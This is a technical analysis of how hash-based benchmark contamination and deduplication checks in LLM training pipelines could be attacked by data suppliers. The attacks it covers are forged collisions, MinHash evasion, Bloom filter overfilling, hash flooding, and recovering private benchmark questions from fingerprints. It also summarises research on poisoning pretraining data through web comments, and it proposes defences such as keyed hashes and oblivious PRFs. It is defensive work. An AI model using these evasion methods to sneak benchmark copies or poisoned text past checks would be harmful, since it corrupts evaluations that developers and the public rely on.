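Exact matching also catches careless copying, which remains common. A working exact check would have found the ZebraLogic puzzles without any embeddings. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* gives another comparison, in which exact matching flagged 83.1% of the CTI-VSP benchmark, more than embeddings did with or without the language model. Dropping the exact check because it misses paraphrases would mean missing the easiest cases.

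Its results are also easy to verify. A person can put the document beside the benchmark item and see the shared words. The K2 Team logged every line it removed, and about two thirds of the removed documents came from just four datasets, so a reader would know where to start. A score of 3 out of 4 for the unfair advantage a sample gives is harder to dispute or reproduce, because it depends on the prompt and the model, and another judge might reasonably give a 2.

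These advantages justify keeping the exact check, but it isn't sufficient on its own. It should probably run on the whole corpus, with embeddings and a judge used only for post-training data and for synthetic datasets, where a model may have reworded a benchmark without anyone asking it to. Some duplicates will still get through, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field beside each main one. A gain on the main benchmark alone would be a warning sign. Yang and colleagues prefer new exams that developers use only once, so that there is nothing to copy or reword before the test.

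## What a data supplier can gain from a hash collision

A supplier can easily get benchmark material past an exact check by rewording it, so a collision is only useful if it achieves something that rewording can't. Nobody seems to have publicly reported a collision attack on a contamination check. The concern is based on attacks against databases, spam filters and forensic tools, and on reasoning about how a training pipeline would respond to the same techniques.

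A pipeline uses hashes in several places besides the benchmark index, and a collision has a different effect in each. (MinHash, in the last row, is a method of finding documents that are nearly the same.)

| Use of the hash | Result of a collision | Who could gain | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden benchmark fingerprints | False match | A competitor of the supplier whose text goes, or a supplier who wants real matches to look like chance | Second-preimage resistance, or collision resistance if the attacker also writes benchmark items |
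| Exemptions from that list | Missed copy | Anyone who can add exempt text | Second-preimage resistance |
| List of approved documents | Missed copy | A supplier who writes both documents | Collision resistance |
| Removal of exact duplicates | Clean document lost | A competitor of its supplier | Second-preimage resistance |
| Bloom filter of text already seen | Clean text lost | A competitor of its supplier | A secret key |
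| MinHash | Near-duplicates kept or clean text lost, even without a collision | A supplier paid by volume, or a competitor | A secret key |

A secret key would also work in the first four rows as long as it stayed secret. In several rows, though, a hostile supplier has a simpler method that needs no collision. The list of approved documents is the main exception.

### Forbidden fingerprints

The hashed index in *K2-Horizon* is a list of forbidden fingerprints, so a collision can only cause clean text to be flagged. A supplier has little to gain from losing its own clean text. It might gain if a competitor lost some, but it doesn't write the competitor's text, so it would have to get a colliding phrase into that text or into the benchmark.

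An attacker can get text into other people's web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections as a way to plant harmful text in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large web crawl, and simulated an attack by replacing real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also survived the later filters. An attacker who tried every page would therefore get text into the training data through about 0.13% of them.

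A saboteur could use the same comment forms to post phrases that collide with benchmark fingerprints. A check that removes a document for one match, without comparing the text, would then discard the page. Posting a real benchmark question would have the same effect and require no computing, so the forged phrase's only advantage is that it is better disguised. Similarly, someone who contributes questions to a public benchmark could write one that collides with a phrase from a competitor's licence notice, or simply quote the notice in the question.

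A threshold makes forgery much harder if an attacker can find collisions only by trial and error. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a check that removes a document when it contains at least 30% of an evaluation item's distinct 13-grams. A 40-word question has 28 of them, so an attacker would need nine collisions with the same question. With a cryptographic digest cut to 64 bits, finding them would take about 220 years at a billion texts per second. An attacker willing to match any question would need less time, but probably still decades. The threshold adds little protection to MurmurHash, because an attacker can calculate each collision directly.

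### Excuses and false accusations

For ordinary data, hash collisions are a poor excuse for a supplier caught with benchmark copies. The running case gives about five accidental matches at 64 bits, while the K2 Team found 197,149 matches in its own corpus. If both figures applied to the same data, about one match in 40,000 would be accidental. A whole copied question also produces a run of matches in the right order, which would almost never happen by chance.

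A supplier who expected to be caught could make the excuse of a hash collision more convincing by planting a few forged phrases in clean documents, waiting for the check to flag them, and presenting them as proof that the check is unreliable. A developer could expose the forgeries by comparing the text, but not if it has only fingerprints of a private benchmark. A full 256-bit digest removes the excuse because a collision could not plausibly happen by chance or be produced deliberately.

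The supplier also needs some protection from a developer who tries one key after another until a clean document produces a false match. Suppose a delivery contains a billion clean n-grams, the index holds ten million fingerprints, and the developer uses a keyed 64-bit hash. Each key has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of producing a false match somewhere in the delivery. At 40 nanoseconds per hash, finding such a key would take about 20 hours on one processor core.

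One false match does damage only under a rule that rejects a document for a single shared n-gram, but such rules exist. Agreeing on the key in public would prevent the trick. A keyed hash with 256 bits of output would also prevent it, because nobody could try enough keys to find a match.

### Exemptions

A collision can cause a missed copy if a program removes fingerprints from the forbidden list. Nguyen and colleagues remove the fingerprints of text that appears in both the training and test splits of a benchmark. Anyone who can add text to the training split could therefore add text with the same fingerprint as a test n-gram, which would remove that fingerprint from the list.

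Filić, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Data Structures in the Wild*, found a close parallel in the cuckoo filter of Redis, a widely used database. A cuckoo filter does much the same job as a Bloom filter but allows deletions. An attacker can construct an item with the same fingerprint and storage positions as a stored one, then ask the filter to delete the new item. The filter will then usually report that the stored item is absent.

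For the contamination check, however, a dishonest contributor does not need a collision, because putting the test question itself in the training split would remove the question's fingerprints just as well.

Rules that ignore common phrases have the same weakness. Filić and colleagues could inflate Redis's estimate of how often any chosen item occurs, so a check that relied on such an estimate might exempt a benchmark n-gram as a common phrase. But a supplier could exceed the ten-match limit in NVIDIA's toolkit without a collision, by including eleven real copies. A stronger hash wouldn't prevent this. The developer would have to review what the rule exempts, or at least refuse to exempt phrases that occur mostly in one supplier's data.

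### Approved documents

Some developers may keep a list of documents that have passed the check, so that the program can skip them when they turn up again. Published descriptions of contamination checks don't seem to mention such lists, but keeping one is an obvious way to save work when a supplier sends a new version of a dataset.

Forensic investigators have long used two kinds of hash list, which Baier and Breitinger describe in *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics*. One lets them skip known harmless files, such as parts of an operating system, and the other picks out known illegal files for inspection. A file whose hash collides with an illegal file's wastes some of the investigator's time, but a file whose hash collides with a harmless file's escapes inspection.

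When a list records approved documents by fingerprint, a new document with the same fingerprint as an approved one is treated as approved too. How hard this is to exploit depends on who wrote the approved document. If someone else wrote it, the supplier has to match a particular fingerprint, which takes about 585 years for a 64-bit hash on the machine assumed above. In that case, a hash with second-preimage resistance is enough to prevent the attack.

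A supplier who writes both documents can find a collision far more easily, because both can be varied. Suppose one is harmless and the other contains benchmark questions, and each has 32 places where either of two wordings would do. That gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, versions of each document. There are 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ways to pair a harmless version with a contaminated one, so with 64-bit fingerprints about one pair should collide. Hashing all the versions takes about nine seconds at a billion per second.

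The supplier delivers the harmless version of that pair first. The developer checks it, finds no benchmark questions and adds its fingerprint to the approved list. When the other version arrives later, the program finds the same fingerprint on the list and skips the check, so that version can contain the questions verbatim.

Only full collision resistance prevents this, so MD5 would be a bad choice even though it still has reasonable second-preimage resistance. A 128-bit digest from a sound hash function would stop most suppliers, but a million machines could find a suitable pair in about ten hours. A 256-bit digest makes the search infeasible.

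A secret key also works, but the list has to last from one delivery to the next, so drawing a new key each time would mean hashing every approved document again. A keyed hash with 256 bits of output is the safest choice, in case the key leaks.

A Bloom filter is unsuitable for an approved list because a supplier with a copy of the filter could try different versions of a contaminated document until the filter accepted one. With a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁸, this would take about 100 million attempts, or a tenth of a second. The spammer in Naor and Yogev's example does much the same without a copy of the filter. Without such an attack, the filter would wrongly approve about 100 of ten billion ordinary documents, and few if any of those would contain benchmark text.

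Approved lists can also fail without a collision. A document that passed last year has never been compared with benchmarks published since, so the list needs to record which benchmarks each approval covers. The developer also has to compute the fingerprint from the delivered text. *Duplodocus CLI*, the documentation for Ai2's duplicate-removal tool, describes an option to use a hash stored with each document instead of hashing the text. This saves time when the developer computed the stored hash, but a supplier who computed it could enter any value.

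An exact check takes so little compute that the best policy may be to check every document again. An approved list is more tempting when the check uses embeddings and a language model, which take thousands of times as much compute. The list would then determine which documents skip that check, so a weak hash would undermine it as well.

### Duplicate removal before the check

Developers usually remove duplicate documents, partly to avoid training repeatedly on the same text. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a program that first hashes whole documents to find exact duplicates, then uses MinHash to find pairs of possible near-duplicates, and finally compares those pairs token by token.

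When two different documents have the same hash, exact duplicate removal discards one of them. This can't hide a benchmark copy if the surviving document still goes through the contamination check. But a supplier could hide one if the developer checks only one document from each group of supposed duplicates, applies the result to the others, and keeps them in the corpus. The group would then work like an approved list, so the hash would need full collision resistance.

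The more likely victim is a competitor. An attacker who knew the competitor's text could try to make another document with the same hash and get it into the corpus first, so that deduplication would remove the competitor's text altogether. Duplodocus uses 128-bit hashes by default, and the attacker would have no realistic chance if these came from a good cryptographic function. The attacker could instead submit an exact copy of the competitor's document, which might cost the competitor a payment but would leave the text in the corpus.

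False matches are easier to cause in a Bloom filter, because several documents can each set some of the bits that make another document appear to be stored. Filić and colleagues demonstrated this on Redis's filter, which uses MurmurHash with a fixed, public seed. They could make any chosen item appear to be stored by inserting at most one crafted string for each of its bit positions. Crafting each string takes about as much work as 258 hash computations, so an item with 27 bit positions would need only about 7,000.

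Their strings were valid ASCII (the basic set of letters, digits and punctuation). By the same reasoning, a string of only lower-case letters and digits, which could survive normalisation, would take about 6.5 million attempts, or well under a second to compute. Part of the string would be nonsense, but the supplier could write the rest freely. Normalisation is therefore weak protection for a check that hashes text with this function.

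SHA-256 would slow the attack on a Bloom filter but not prevent it, because the filter reduces the full digest to positions in an array. A filter for ten billion documents with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁸ takes up about 48 GB. An attacker could cover all 27 positions that the filter checks for a given document by generating about 55 billion documents, which would take roughly a minute. *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters* warns about developers who shorten cryptographic digests without considering the security consequences, and demonstrates attacks on a web crawler, a spam filter and a web cache.

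When Filić and colleagues reported their findings in 2024, Redis disputed that hostile inputs were a fair test of these structures, but agreed to consider random seeds and other hash functions. The developers of a duplicate filter might well raise the same objection. It is reasonable if all of a tool's users trust one another, but less so if a developer buys data from competing suppliers and puts it all through one filter.

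### MinHash

MinHash estimates the *Jaccard similarity* of two documents without comparing them n-gram by n-gram. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct n-grams the documents share divided by the number that occur in either. If two documents have 100 distinct n-grams each and share 80, there are 120 in total, so the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67.

The program hashes every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest value. With a good hash, each of the 120 n-grams across the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest value. If that n-gram is one of the 80 shared ones, both documents have the same smallest value. If not, their smallest values differ, barring a collision. So the chance that the two values agree equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the smallest values form the document's *signature*. The share of positions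 where two signatures agree estimates the similarity.

Comparing every pair of signatures in a large corpus would still take too long. *FineWeb2* (2025), on a multilingual web dataset, uses 5-grams and divides each signature into 14 groups of eight values. In the usual arrangement, two documents become candidates if all eight values agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

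1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 99.96% at 0.9. *FineWeb2* keeps one document from each cluster of similar documents and records the cluster's size.

All this assumes that the text is independent of the hash functions. If the functions are public, a supplier can compute a document's signature before delivering it and change the document until it has the signature the supplier wants. In *The Case of Adversarial Inputs for Secure Similarity Approximation Protocols*, Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos showed that small changes can make two nearly identical sets look entirely different. In one test, adding five words to a 1,181-word email reduced the estimated similarity to zero, although the true similarity was still above 99%.

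That signature had only five values, which made the attack easy. But with 200 values and sets of 10,000 elements, changing about 2% of a set still made every value differ in 94% of trials. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos used sets of words and numbers rather than overlapping 5-grams, so a supplier who wanted readable text would have less freedom. They didn't test the grouped comparison, but it depends on the same predictable values.

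Replacing the hash with SHA-256 wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't need a collision. The supplier only has to know which values the program will compute, and anyone can compute SHA-256. Baier and Breitinger found a similar weakness in ssdeep, a forensic tool that cuts files into pieces and hashes each one. They could alter an illegal file so that the tool no longer recognised it but its meaning to a person stayed the same.

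A supplier paid by volume could evade MinHash to sell the same text many times over. It could also keep many near-copies of a reworded benchmark question in the corpus where duplicate removal would have left one. The extra copies matter because, in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models gained more from a question the more often it appeared in their training data. A later n-gram check would still catch a verbatim benchmark question. But if the developer instead used MinHash to compare documents with benchmark items, evading it would cause the developer to miss copies.

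The opposite trick, making unrelated documents look alike, could remove a competitor's text. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos left open whether this works against MinHash. *On the Security of the K Minimum Values (KMV) Sketch* (2021) shows that attackers can raise or lower similarity estimates in a related method that also keeps the smallest hash values, and confirms this on a widely used software library. The token-by-token comparison in *Beam Model Technical Report* would catch most false duplicates, although the program skips it for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters. The comparison can't recover near-duplicates that MinHash failed to pair.

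### Keeping the signatures secret

The remedy is to compute signatures with a secret key, so that a supplier can't predict them. For organisations that want to compare confidential files, Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos propose a separate server that keeps the random values private and helps each party compute its signatures. A model developer computes all the signatures itself, so it doesn't need a separate server and only has to keep the key secret from its suppliers.

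Common tools don't use a secret seed by default. The example configuration for Duplodocus sets its MinHash seed to 42, and a supplier could guess that many users leave it there. A secret seed would help, but only with a hash that uses the seed securely. *Foldhash*'s documentation recommends one of its two versions for MinHash because that version's output is statistically even, but warns against relying on either for security.

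Signatures made with different keys aren't comparable, so the developer needs one key for the whole corpus. *Mitigation strategies* discusses similar summaries used for counting people and points out that changing the secret means recomputing every summary from the original data. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos raise the same objection to drawing new random values for each batch.

A developer could afford to recompute a training corpus's signatures before each major training run, after all the data has arrived. *FineWeb2*'s settings use 112 values per signature. Even if each value needed its own keyed hash at 40 nanoseconds, recomputing the signatures for 10¹³ n-grams would take about 12,400 core-hours, or $620 at five cents per core-hour.

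A supplier might still learn from the results. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) studies an attacker who repeatedly queries a similarity index and uses the answers to find items that the index wrongly misses. The experiments use bit strings, not documents, but a supplier who saw exactly which near-copies the developer removed could try something similar. The developer could reduce this risk by reporting only the total number of duplicates in each delivery, or by changing the key before accepting the next one.

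## Whether chosen data can slow or overload the check

A supplier that can't get benchmark copies past the check might still try to make the check so slow that the developer skips it. Attackers slow down web servers with hash flooding, filling a hash table with text that collides. A contamination check mostly stores the benchmark's text rather than the supplier's, so the benchmark lookup is harder to overload than the steps around it.

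### How hash flooding works

A simple hash table stores strings in many short lists, using each string's hash to choose its list. Before adding a string, the program compares it with those already in its list. With ordinary data, most lists hold only a string or two, so storing n strings takes about n steps. If all n strings belong in the same list, the second needs one comparison, the third two, and the last n − 1. The total is n(n − 1)/2, which grows with n².

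Aumasson and colleagues give the example of 200,000 colliding strings of ten bytes each, only 2 MB in total. They estimate that these require about 4 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, which would take at least ten seconds on a 2 GHz machine. The correct count is half that, about 2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, which would still take ten seconds at one comparison per clock cycle.

According to Aumasson and Bernstein, the name "hash flooding" dates from 1999, when Bernstein's program dnscache included a defence against it. In 2011 Klink and Wälde showed that 500 KB of chosen data could keep a PHP web server busy for a minute.

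A new case appeared in March 2026 in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Node.js rated the flaw as medium severity. Cheung explains in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* that the software hashed numbers written as text, such as "1234", in a way anyone could predict. An attacker could send about 131,000 numbers to fill the places where the program would look for "1234", then send "1234" 131,000 times. Each repetition made the program search through all the filled places, which took about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ steps in total. This message of about 2 MB could stall a powerful laptop for about half a minute.

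### Stored text and looked-up text

The Node.js attack requires control of both the stored text and the lookups, but a data supplier normally controls only the lookups. The instructions for WIMBD, a corpus-analysis tool (*Finding Overlaps in text and urls*), and the code of alimentar, a library for preparing datasets, both follow this pattern. The supplier's text is not added to the index, so collisions within the benchmark itself limit how long any lookup can take.

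If the running case's ten million fingerprints are stored in a table of 2²⁴ lists (about 16.8 million), the longest list would probably have eight or nine entries. A supplier who knew the hash and the benchmark could make every n-gram hash to that list. At a nanosecond per comparison, eight extra comparisons for each of 10¹³ n-grams would add about 22 core-hours, or around a dollar of computing. The scan might even run faster, because the processor could keep that one list in its cache instead of fetching different lists from main memory.

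Someone who writes benchmark questions can get text stored in the index, though. Suppose a contributor added 10,000 8-grams that all collide in one list, which would take about 2,000 questions of 40 words if the phrases didn't overlap. A supplier working with the contributor could then force 10,000 comparisons per lookup, or about 28 core-hours for every ten billion n-grams aimed at that list. But the developer builds the index before scanning, so it can measure the longest list and rebuild the table with a different key if that list looks suspiciously long.

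Some checks may also store the supplier's text briefly, for example by putting all of a document's n-grams in a temporary table to count the different ones. A 2 MB document can hold about 42,000 separate eight-word phrases, and if they all collided, the program would need about 0.9 seconds at the rate assumed above. A 200 MB document would take about two and a half hours. Splitting it into 100 parts, each with its own table, would cut this to about 88 seconds, so limiting document length is a good defence.

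### Flooding the duplicate filter

Duplicate removal is more exposed because the program has to keep a record of each document to recognise later copies. If the time in the ten-second example grows with the square of the number of strings, ten million colliding documents would occupy one processor core for about seven hours, and 100 million for about a month.

SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the table uses only enough of each digest to pick a list, so documents with different digests can end up in the same one. With 2²⁴ lists, a supplier would have to try about 16.8 million versions of a document to get one into the chosen list. Preparing ten million such documents would take about two days on a machine that computes a billion hashes per second. A table for ten billion documents might have 2³⁴ lists, and the same work would then take more than five years on one machine, or two days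 on a thousand.

Some table designs fail much sooner. *On (not) using “cryptographic hashes” for hash table keys* gives the example of an extendible hash table, which uses the first bits of each hash to look up a list in a directory. When a list is full, the table may have to keep doubling the directory until the entries separate. If each list holds only one entry, two hashes that share their first 40 bits force the directory to grow to around 2⁴⁰ slots, and the program runs out of memory. About a million SHA-256 digests have a good chance of containing such a pair. If each list holds four entries, the attacker needs five matching hashes, which takes roughly four billion trials.

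The search for near-duplicates can also become very slow without hash collisions. If a supplier sends 100,000 slightly different copies of a document, MinHash will correctly group them, leaving about five billion pairs to compare. At ten microseconds per pair, that would take about 14 hours. Reflection's program skips the pairwise comparison for highly repetitive clusters, presumably to avoid this kind of delay.

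### Overfilling a Bloom filter

Chosen text can fill a Bloom filter with ones faster than ordinary text does, although the filter has no lists to lengthen. Ordinary documents often hash to bits that are already set, but a supplier who can predict the positions can choose documents that hash only to bits that are still zero.

In *Security and Privacy of Hash-Based Software Applications* (2017), Kumar calculates that n chosen items set nk bits in a filter with k hash functions, compared with about 0.72nk for ordinary items. In one example with 3,200 bits, 600 items and four hash functions, the false-match rate would rise from 0.077 to (2,400/3,200)⁴, or about 0.32. Filić and colleagues tried a similar attack on a Redis filter designed for 1,024 items and a false-match rate of at most 2%. They raised the rate to about 11%, or to 8% with a method that needed about half as many hash computations.

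More hash functions make the relative increase larger. The duplicate filter in the previous section had 27 of them and room for ten billion documents. Applying the same formulas to it gives:

| Documents in the filter | Bits set to one | False matches per billion new documents |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number, all ordinary | 50% | 7 |
| Planned number, supplier chooses the first tenth | 50% | 8 |
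| Planned number, supplier chooses the last tenth | 53% | 43 |
| Planned number, supplier chooses all | 69% | 50,000 |
| Twice the planned number, all ordinary | 75% | 420,000 |

A supplier who provides a tenth of the corpus can't do much damage this way. If its documents are added first, suitable ones are easy to find because the filter is nearly empty, but later documents would have set most of those bits anyway. Adding them last has more effect, but each document must then hash to 27 bits that are still zero in a filter that is almost half ones. Finding a billion such documents would take about seven years at a billion trials per second.

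A supplier can do more harm than any of this, without hashing anything, by sending far more documents than the developer planned for. The developer should count the documents added and start a new filter when the current one reaches its limit.

Another option is to choose the filter's settings for the worst case. *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters* criticises the usual practice of choosing them for average data. In Kumar's example, using two hash functions instead of four would limit the false-match rate under attack to about 0.14, but would raise the rate with ordinary data from 0.077 to about 0.10.

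A keyed hash stops the supplier from predicting the positions. Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures*, prove that a pseudorandom function limits the damage even if the attacker can see the filter's contents, provided the key stays secret. They needed roughly twice the storage for a Bloom filter, and three times for a cuckoo filter, to guarantee the original false-match rate against such an attacker. They leave open whether that much extra storage is necessary. Doubling the duplicate filter from 48 GB to 96 GB would be practical, but it is probably not justified if the supplier never sees the filter.

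### Extra work without collisions

A supplier can also slow the benchmark lookup by using real benchmark phrases. Suppose an eight-word stock phrase occurs in 5,000 benchmark items, and the program updates a score for each item whenever it finds the phrase. A billion words of that phrase repeated would trigger about 6 × 10¹¹ updates. At ten nanoseconds each, these would take 1.7 core-hours, or 1,700 core-hours for a trillion words. Anyone could produce this text with copy and paste, but the developer can defeat the attack by counting each phrase only once per document.

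A Bloom filter used as a first pass lets through benchmark phrases and clean phrases that happen to match, and each one needs a second lookup. Naor and Yogev describe an attacker who finds false matches by timing a web cache and then makes almost every request cause a slow disk lookup. *Bloom filters, adaptivity, and the dictionary problem* points out that an attacker can repeat a known false match, and proposes filters that adapt after each mistake. In the contamination check, the second lookup uses a small table in memory. Even if all 10¹³ n-grams needed one, at 100 nanoseconds each, the lookups would add about 280 core-hours, or $14.

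Flooding the check with suspicious samples costs the developer much more if a language model has to judge possible paraphrases. At an assumed cent per judgement, a million samples would cost $10,000. NVIDIA's method avoids this by sending the judge at most 24 samples per benchmark question. But a supplier could fill those 24 places with lightly edited copies of a question, leaving a more thoroughly reworded copy unexamined. The developer could counter this by removing the contaminated samples and repeating the search until it finds no more.

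### Secret keys and better tables

For tables that store the supplier's text, a keyed hash makes flooding far less efficient. Aumasson and Bernstein estimate that an attacker would have to send about n² strings to get n that collide. For the 200,000 colliding strings in the earlier example, that means about 4 × 10¹⁰ strings, or 400 GB instead of 2 MB. Their estimate assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can see where every string goes, while a supplier who hands over files and waits for a decision sees much less.

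They also warn that lookup times can reveal collisions in a weaker keyed hash, such as a simple sum. This hardly matters when the developer checks a delivery offline with a new key.

Secret keys don't help if the software uses them badly. When V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js, switched to rapidhash, a configuration gap left the hash without a random seed, which Node.js fixed in July 2025. For the 2026 flaw, Cheung rejected XORing each number with a secret, because numbers with the same low bits would still have matching low bits afterwards. Go's maintainers don't promise protection against flooding. In the bug report on Go's fallback hash, colliding inputs raised the time per operation from about 18 to 2,000 nanoseconds.

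Some critics think the design of a hash table matters more than its hash function. perl11's *The dangerous SipHash myth* argues that SipHash protects a table only while its seed is secret, and that programs often leak their seeds. Someone with the seed can find colliding strings by brute force, whichever hash function the table uses. In one example, inserting 64,000 colliding keys takes 32 seconds instead of 0.01. It recommends tables that handle collisions better than plain lists do.

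A secret key protects a hash table with simple lists, as the n² estimate shows, and a key drawn after delivery can't leak in time to help the supplier. The critics are right about leaked seeds, but they go too far in claiming that no hash function can ever protect such a table. Aumasson and Bernstein acknowledge that some data structures avoid the problem entirely by guaranteeing that n insertions take at most about n log n steps. With a balanced tree, inserting 200,000 colliding strings would take only around 3.5 million comparisons.

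Duplicate removal can get the same guarantee by sorting the fingerprints, which puts equal ones next to each other. The developer has the whole delivery in advance, so there is little need for instant lookups in a table. If a table is more convenient, *On (not) using “cryptographic hashes” for hash table keys* suggests applying SipHash to the SHA-256 digest. The program can then use the SipHash value to choose the list and compare the full digests to decide whether two documents are the same.

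### Limits on work

Input limits also help, but attackers can get around some of them. Aumasson and colleagues found that a limit in the web framework Rails stopped their attack through web forms, so they sent the data as JSON instead. Limits on total size are harder to avoid. Cheung mentions that Express, a popular web framework for Node.js, accepts only 100 KB per message by default. If processing time grows with the square of the message size, a 100 KB message would cause a delay of less than a tenth of a second instead of half a minute.

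Limiting how many entries the program searches in a list is risky for the benchmark index. Dnscache stopped searching after 100 entries, which is fine for a cache because it can fetch the information again. A contamination check that did this could miss a verbatim copy whose fingerprint was further down the list. A time limit carries the same risk if the program accepts documents that exceed it, since a supplier could hide benchmark questions in documents designed to be slow to check. The program should reject documents that exceed the time limit or set them aside for a slower check.

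## Whether fingerprints can be shared without revealing the benchmark

The checks described so far assume that the developer has the benchmark. Some owners keep their items private so that nobody can train on them, but an owner who tests a model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way.

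An owner might therefore want developers and suppliers to search for copies, and could give them a list of fingerprints instead of the questions. But anyone who can check a document against the list can also check a guess at a question.

### Fast hashes leak the most

MurmurHash3 can be run backwards, so someone who knows all of a phrase except one four-byte block can calculate that block from the fingerprint without guessing.

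A rolling polynomial hash is worse. Its guarantees, like those that Lemire and Kaser studied, limit collisions and don't hide anything. Suppose an owner publishes the fingerprints of a question's 13-grams in order, along with the key k that others need to compute their own. If neighbouring fingerprints are H₁ and H₂, then

H₂ − kH₁ = kx₁₄ − k¹⁴x₁ (mod p)

Here x₁ is the token that leaves the window and x₁₄ is the one that enters. An attacker tries each of 50,000 possible tokens for x₁ and solves for x₁₄. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a wrong guess almost never gives a number that belongs to a real token, so each consecutive pair of fingerprints reveals two tokens. A 40-token question has 28 fingerprints, which form 27 consecutive pairs, so the attacker can recover the whole text in about 1.4 million trials.

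Hashes that measure similarity also leak information about their inputs. In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) attacked FLoC, a Google proposal for targeted advertising. Using only its hashes, they reconstructed at least 10% of the browsing history of 30% of users.

### Guessing the text behind a digest

An attacker can't reverse SHA-256 but can hash a guess and check whether the result is in the list. Testing all 10¹³ n-grams of a web corpus at a billion per second takes less than three hours and reveals every listed n-gram that occurs in the corpus. If the benchmark's wording is original, most of these matches will be stock phrases, but each one helps the attacker guess the text around it.

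Marone and Van Durme (2023) explain in *Data Portraits* that if a list contains every n-gram of a text, an attacker can extend a known n-gram by guessing one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker who knows the first eight words of a 40-word question needs at most 1.6 million guesses to find the other 32, which takes less than two milliseconds. An attacker who has recovered many n-grams can also join them where they overlap, as *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes for hidden documents in a search system.

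An attacker doesn't need a starting phrase to recover a question written from a known template. Suppose the attacker knows the form of the baker question but not its numbers. The first 8-gram, "a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls", has two of them. If both are below 100, there are 99 × 99 = 9,801 possibilities, which take about ten microseconds to try. The only number still unknown in the 8-gram "trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45" is then the number of rolls sold. It can't exceed 72, the number baked, so 72 guesses are enough. The attacker now has the full question and can work out the answer, 27.

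Publishing one digest of the whole question would help very little, because the three numbers have only about 24.5 million possible combinations. Even if the attacker also had to guess "baker", "trays" and "rolls" from lists of 1,000 words each, they could recover the first 8-gram in less than three hours.

An owner could try to make guessing harder in several ways:

- A public salt, which is a random value added to each input, makes precomputed tables useless but doesn't slow down new guesses.
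- A deliberately slow hash costs the honest developer more than the attacker. At a millisecond per hash, scanning the corpus would take 2.8 million core-hours, while guessing the baker's first two numbers would take ten seconds.
- Shorter digests make guesses ambiguous. Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, shorten the SHA-256 digests of single words so that several words share each value. With overlapping 8-grams, though, a wrong word in the middle of a question would have to fit eight fingerprints at once, so the ambiguity soon disappears.
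- Publishing only n-grams that don't overlap forces the attacker to guess eight words at a time. This is a real improvement, but a language model could narrow the choices. With 20 candidates for each word, eight words would take 26 seconds, and with 100 candidates about 116 days.

The US Federal Trade Commission gave a similar warning about personal data in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024).

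A hostile supplier may not need to recover the questions. It can use the list of fingerprints to run the check privately, find the passages that would be flagged, and change a few words in each until they pass. A developer who wants a higher score could use the same list to find test questions in its own corpus and train on them more often. An honest supplier would run the same search to remove them, so the benchmark's owner can't tell the two apart.

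### Keeping the key with the owner

The simplest alternative is a keyed hash that only the benchmark's owner can compute. The owner hashes the benchmark and the training text with the same key and reports which documents match. Developers never receive the key or the fingerprints, so they can't test guesses about the benchmark's text on their own.

Hashing the whole corpus with SipHash takes only about 111 core-hours, but the developer has to give an outsider the training data. A supplier might agree to that for a small dataset, though a large developer probably wouldn't hand over 40 terabytes of text, some of it confidential or under licence.

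### An oblivious pseudorandom function

An oblivious pseudorandom function lets the owner apply the key to a text without seeing it. *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, specifies a version based on elliptic curves. Points on these curves can be multiplied by whole numbers, but dividing one point by another is infeasible.

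The developer converts an n-gram to a point P, multiplies P by a random number r and sends rP to the owner. The owner multiplies rP by the secret key k and returns krP. The developer then cancels r to get kP and hashes kP with the n-gram to produce the fingerprint.

Ordinary numbers modulo 101 show the arithmetic. Let P = 20, r = 7 and k = 5. The developer sends 7 × 20 = 140, which leaves 39. The owner returns 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves 94. Multiplying by 29 cancels the 7, because 7 × 29 = 203 leaves 1, and 94 × 29 leaves 100. That is 5 × 20, as it should be. (With ordinary numbers the developer could find k by division, which is why the real protocol uses curves.)

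The owner learns nothing about P, even with unlimited computing power, because r is random. The developer learns one fingerprint per query and nothing useful about the key k. The owner can also prove that it used the right key.

The closest working example is SecureDNA, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). It checks orders for synthetic DNA against a confidential list of dangerous sequences by cutting each order into fixed-length pieces and looking for exact matches, much like an n-gram check. Baum and colleagues first considered plain and keyed hashes but rejected both, because anyone who can compute the hash can try every likely input. In their design, key servers limit queries to the number DNA manufacturers could plausibly need.

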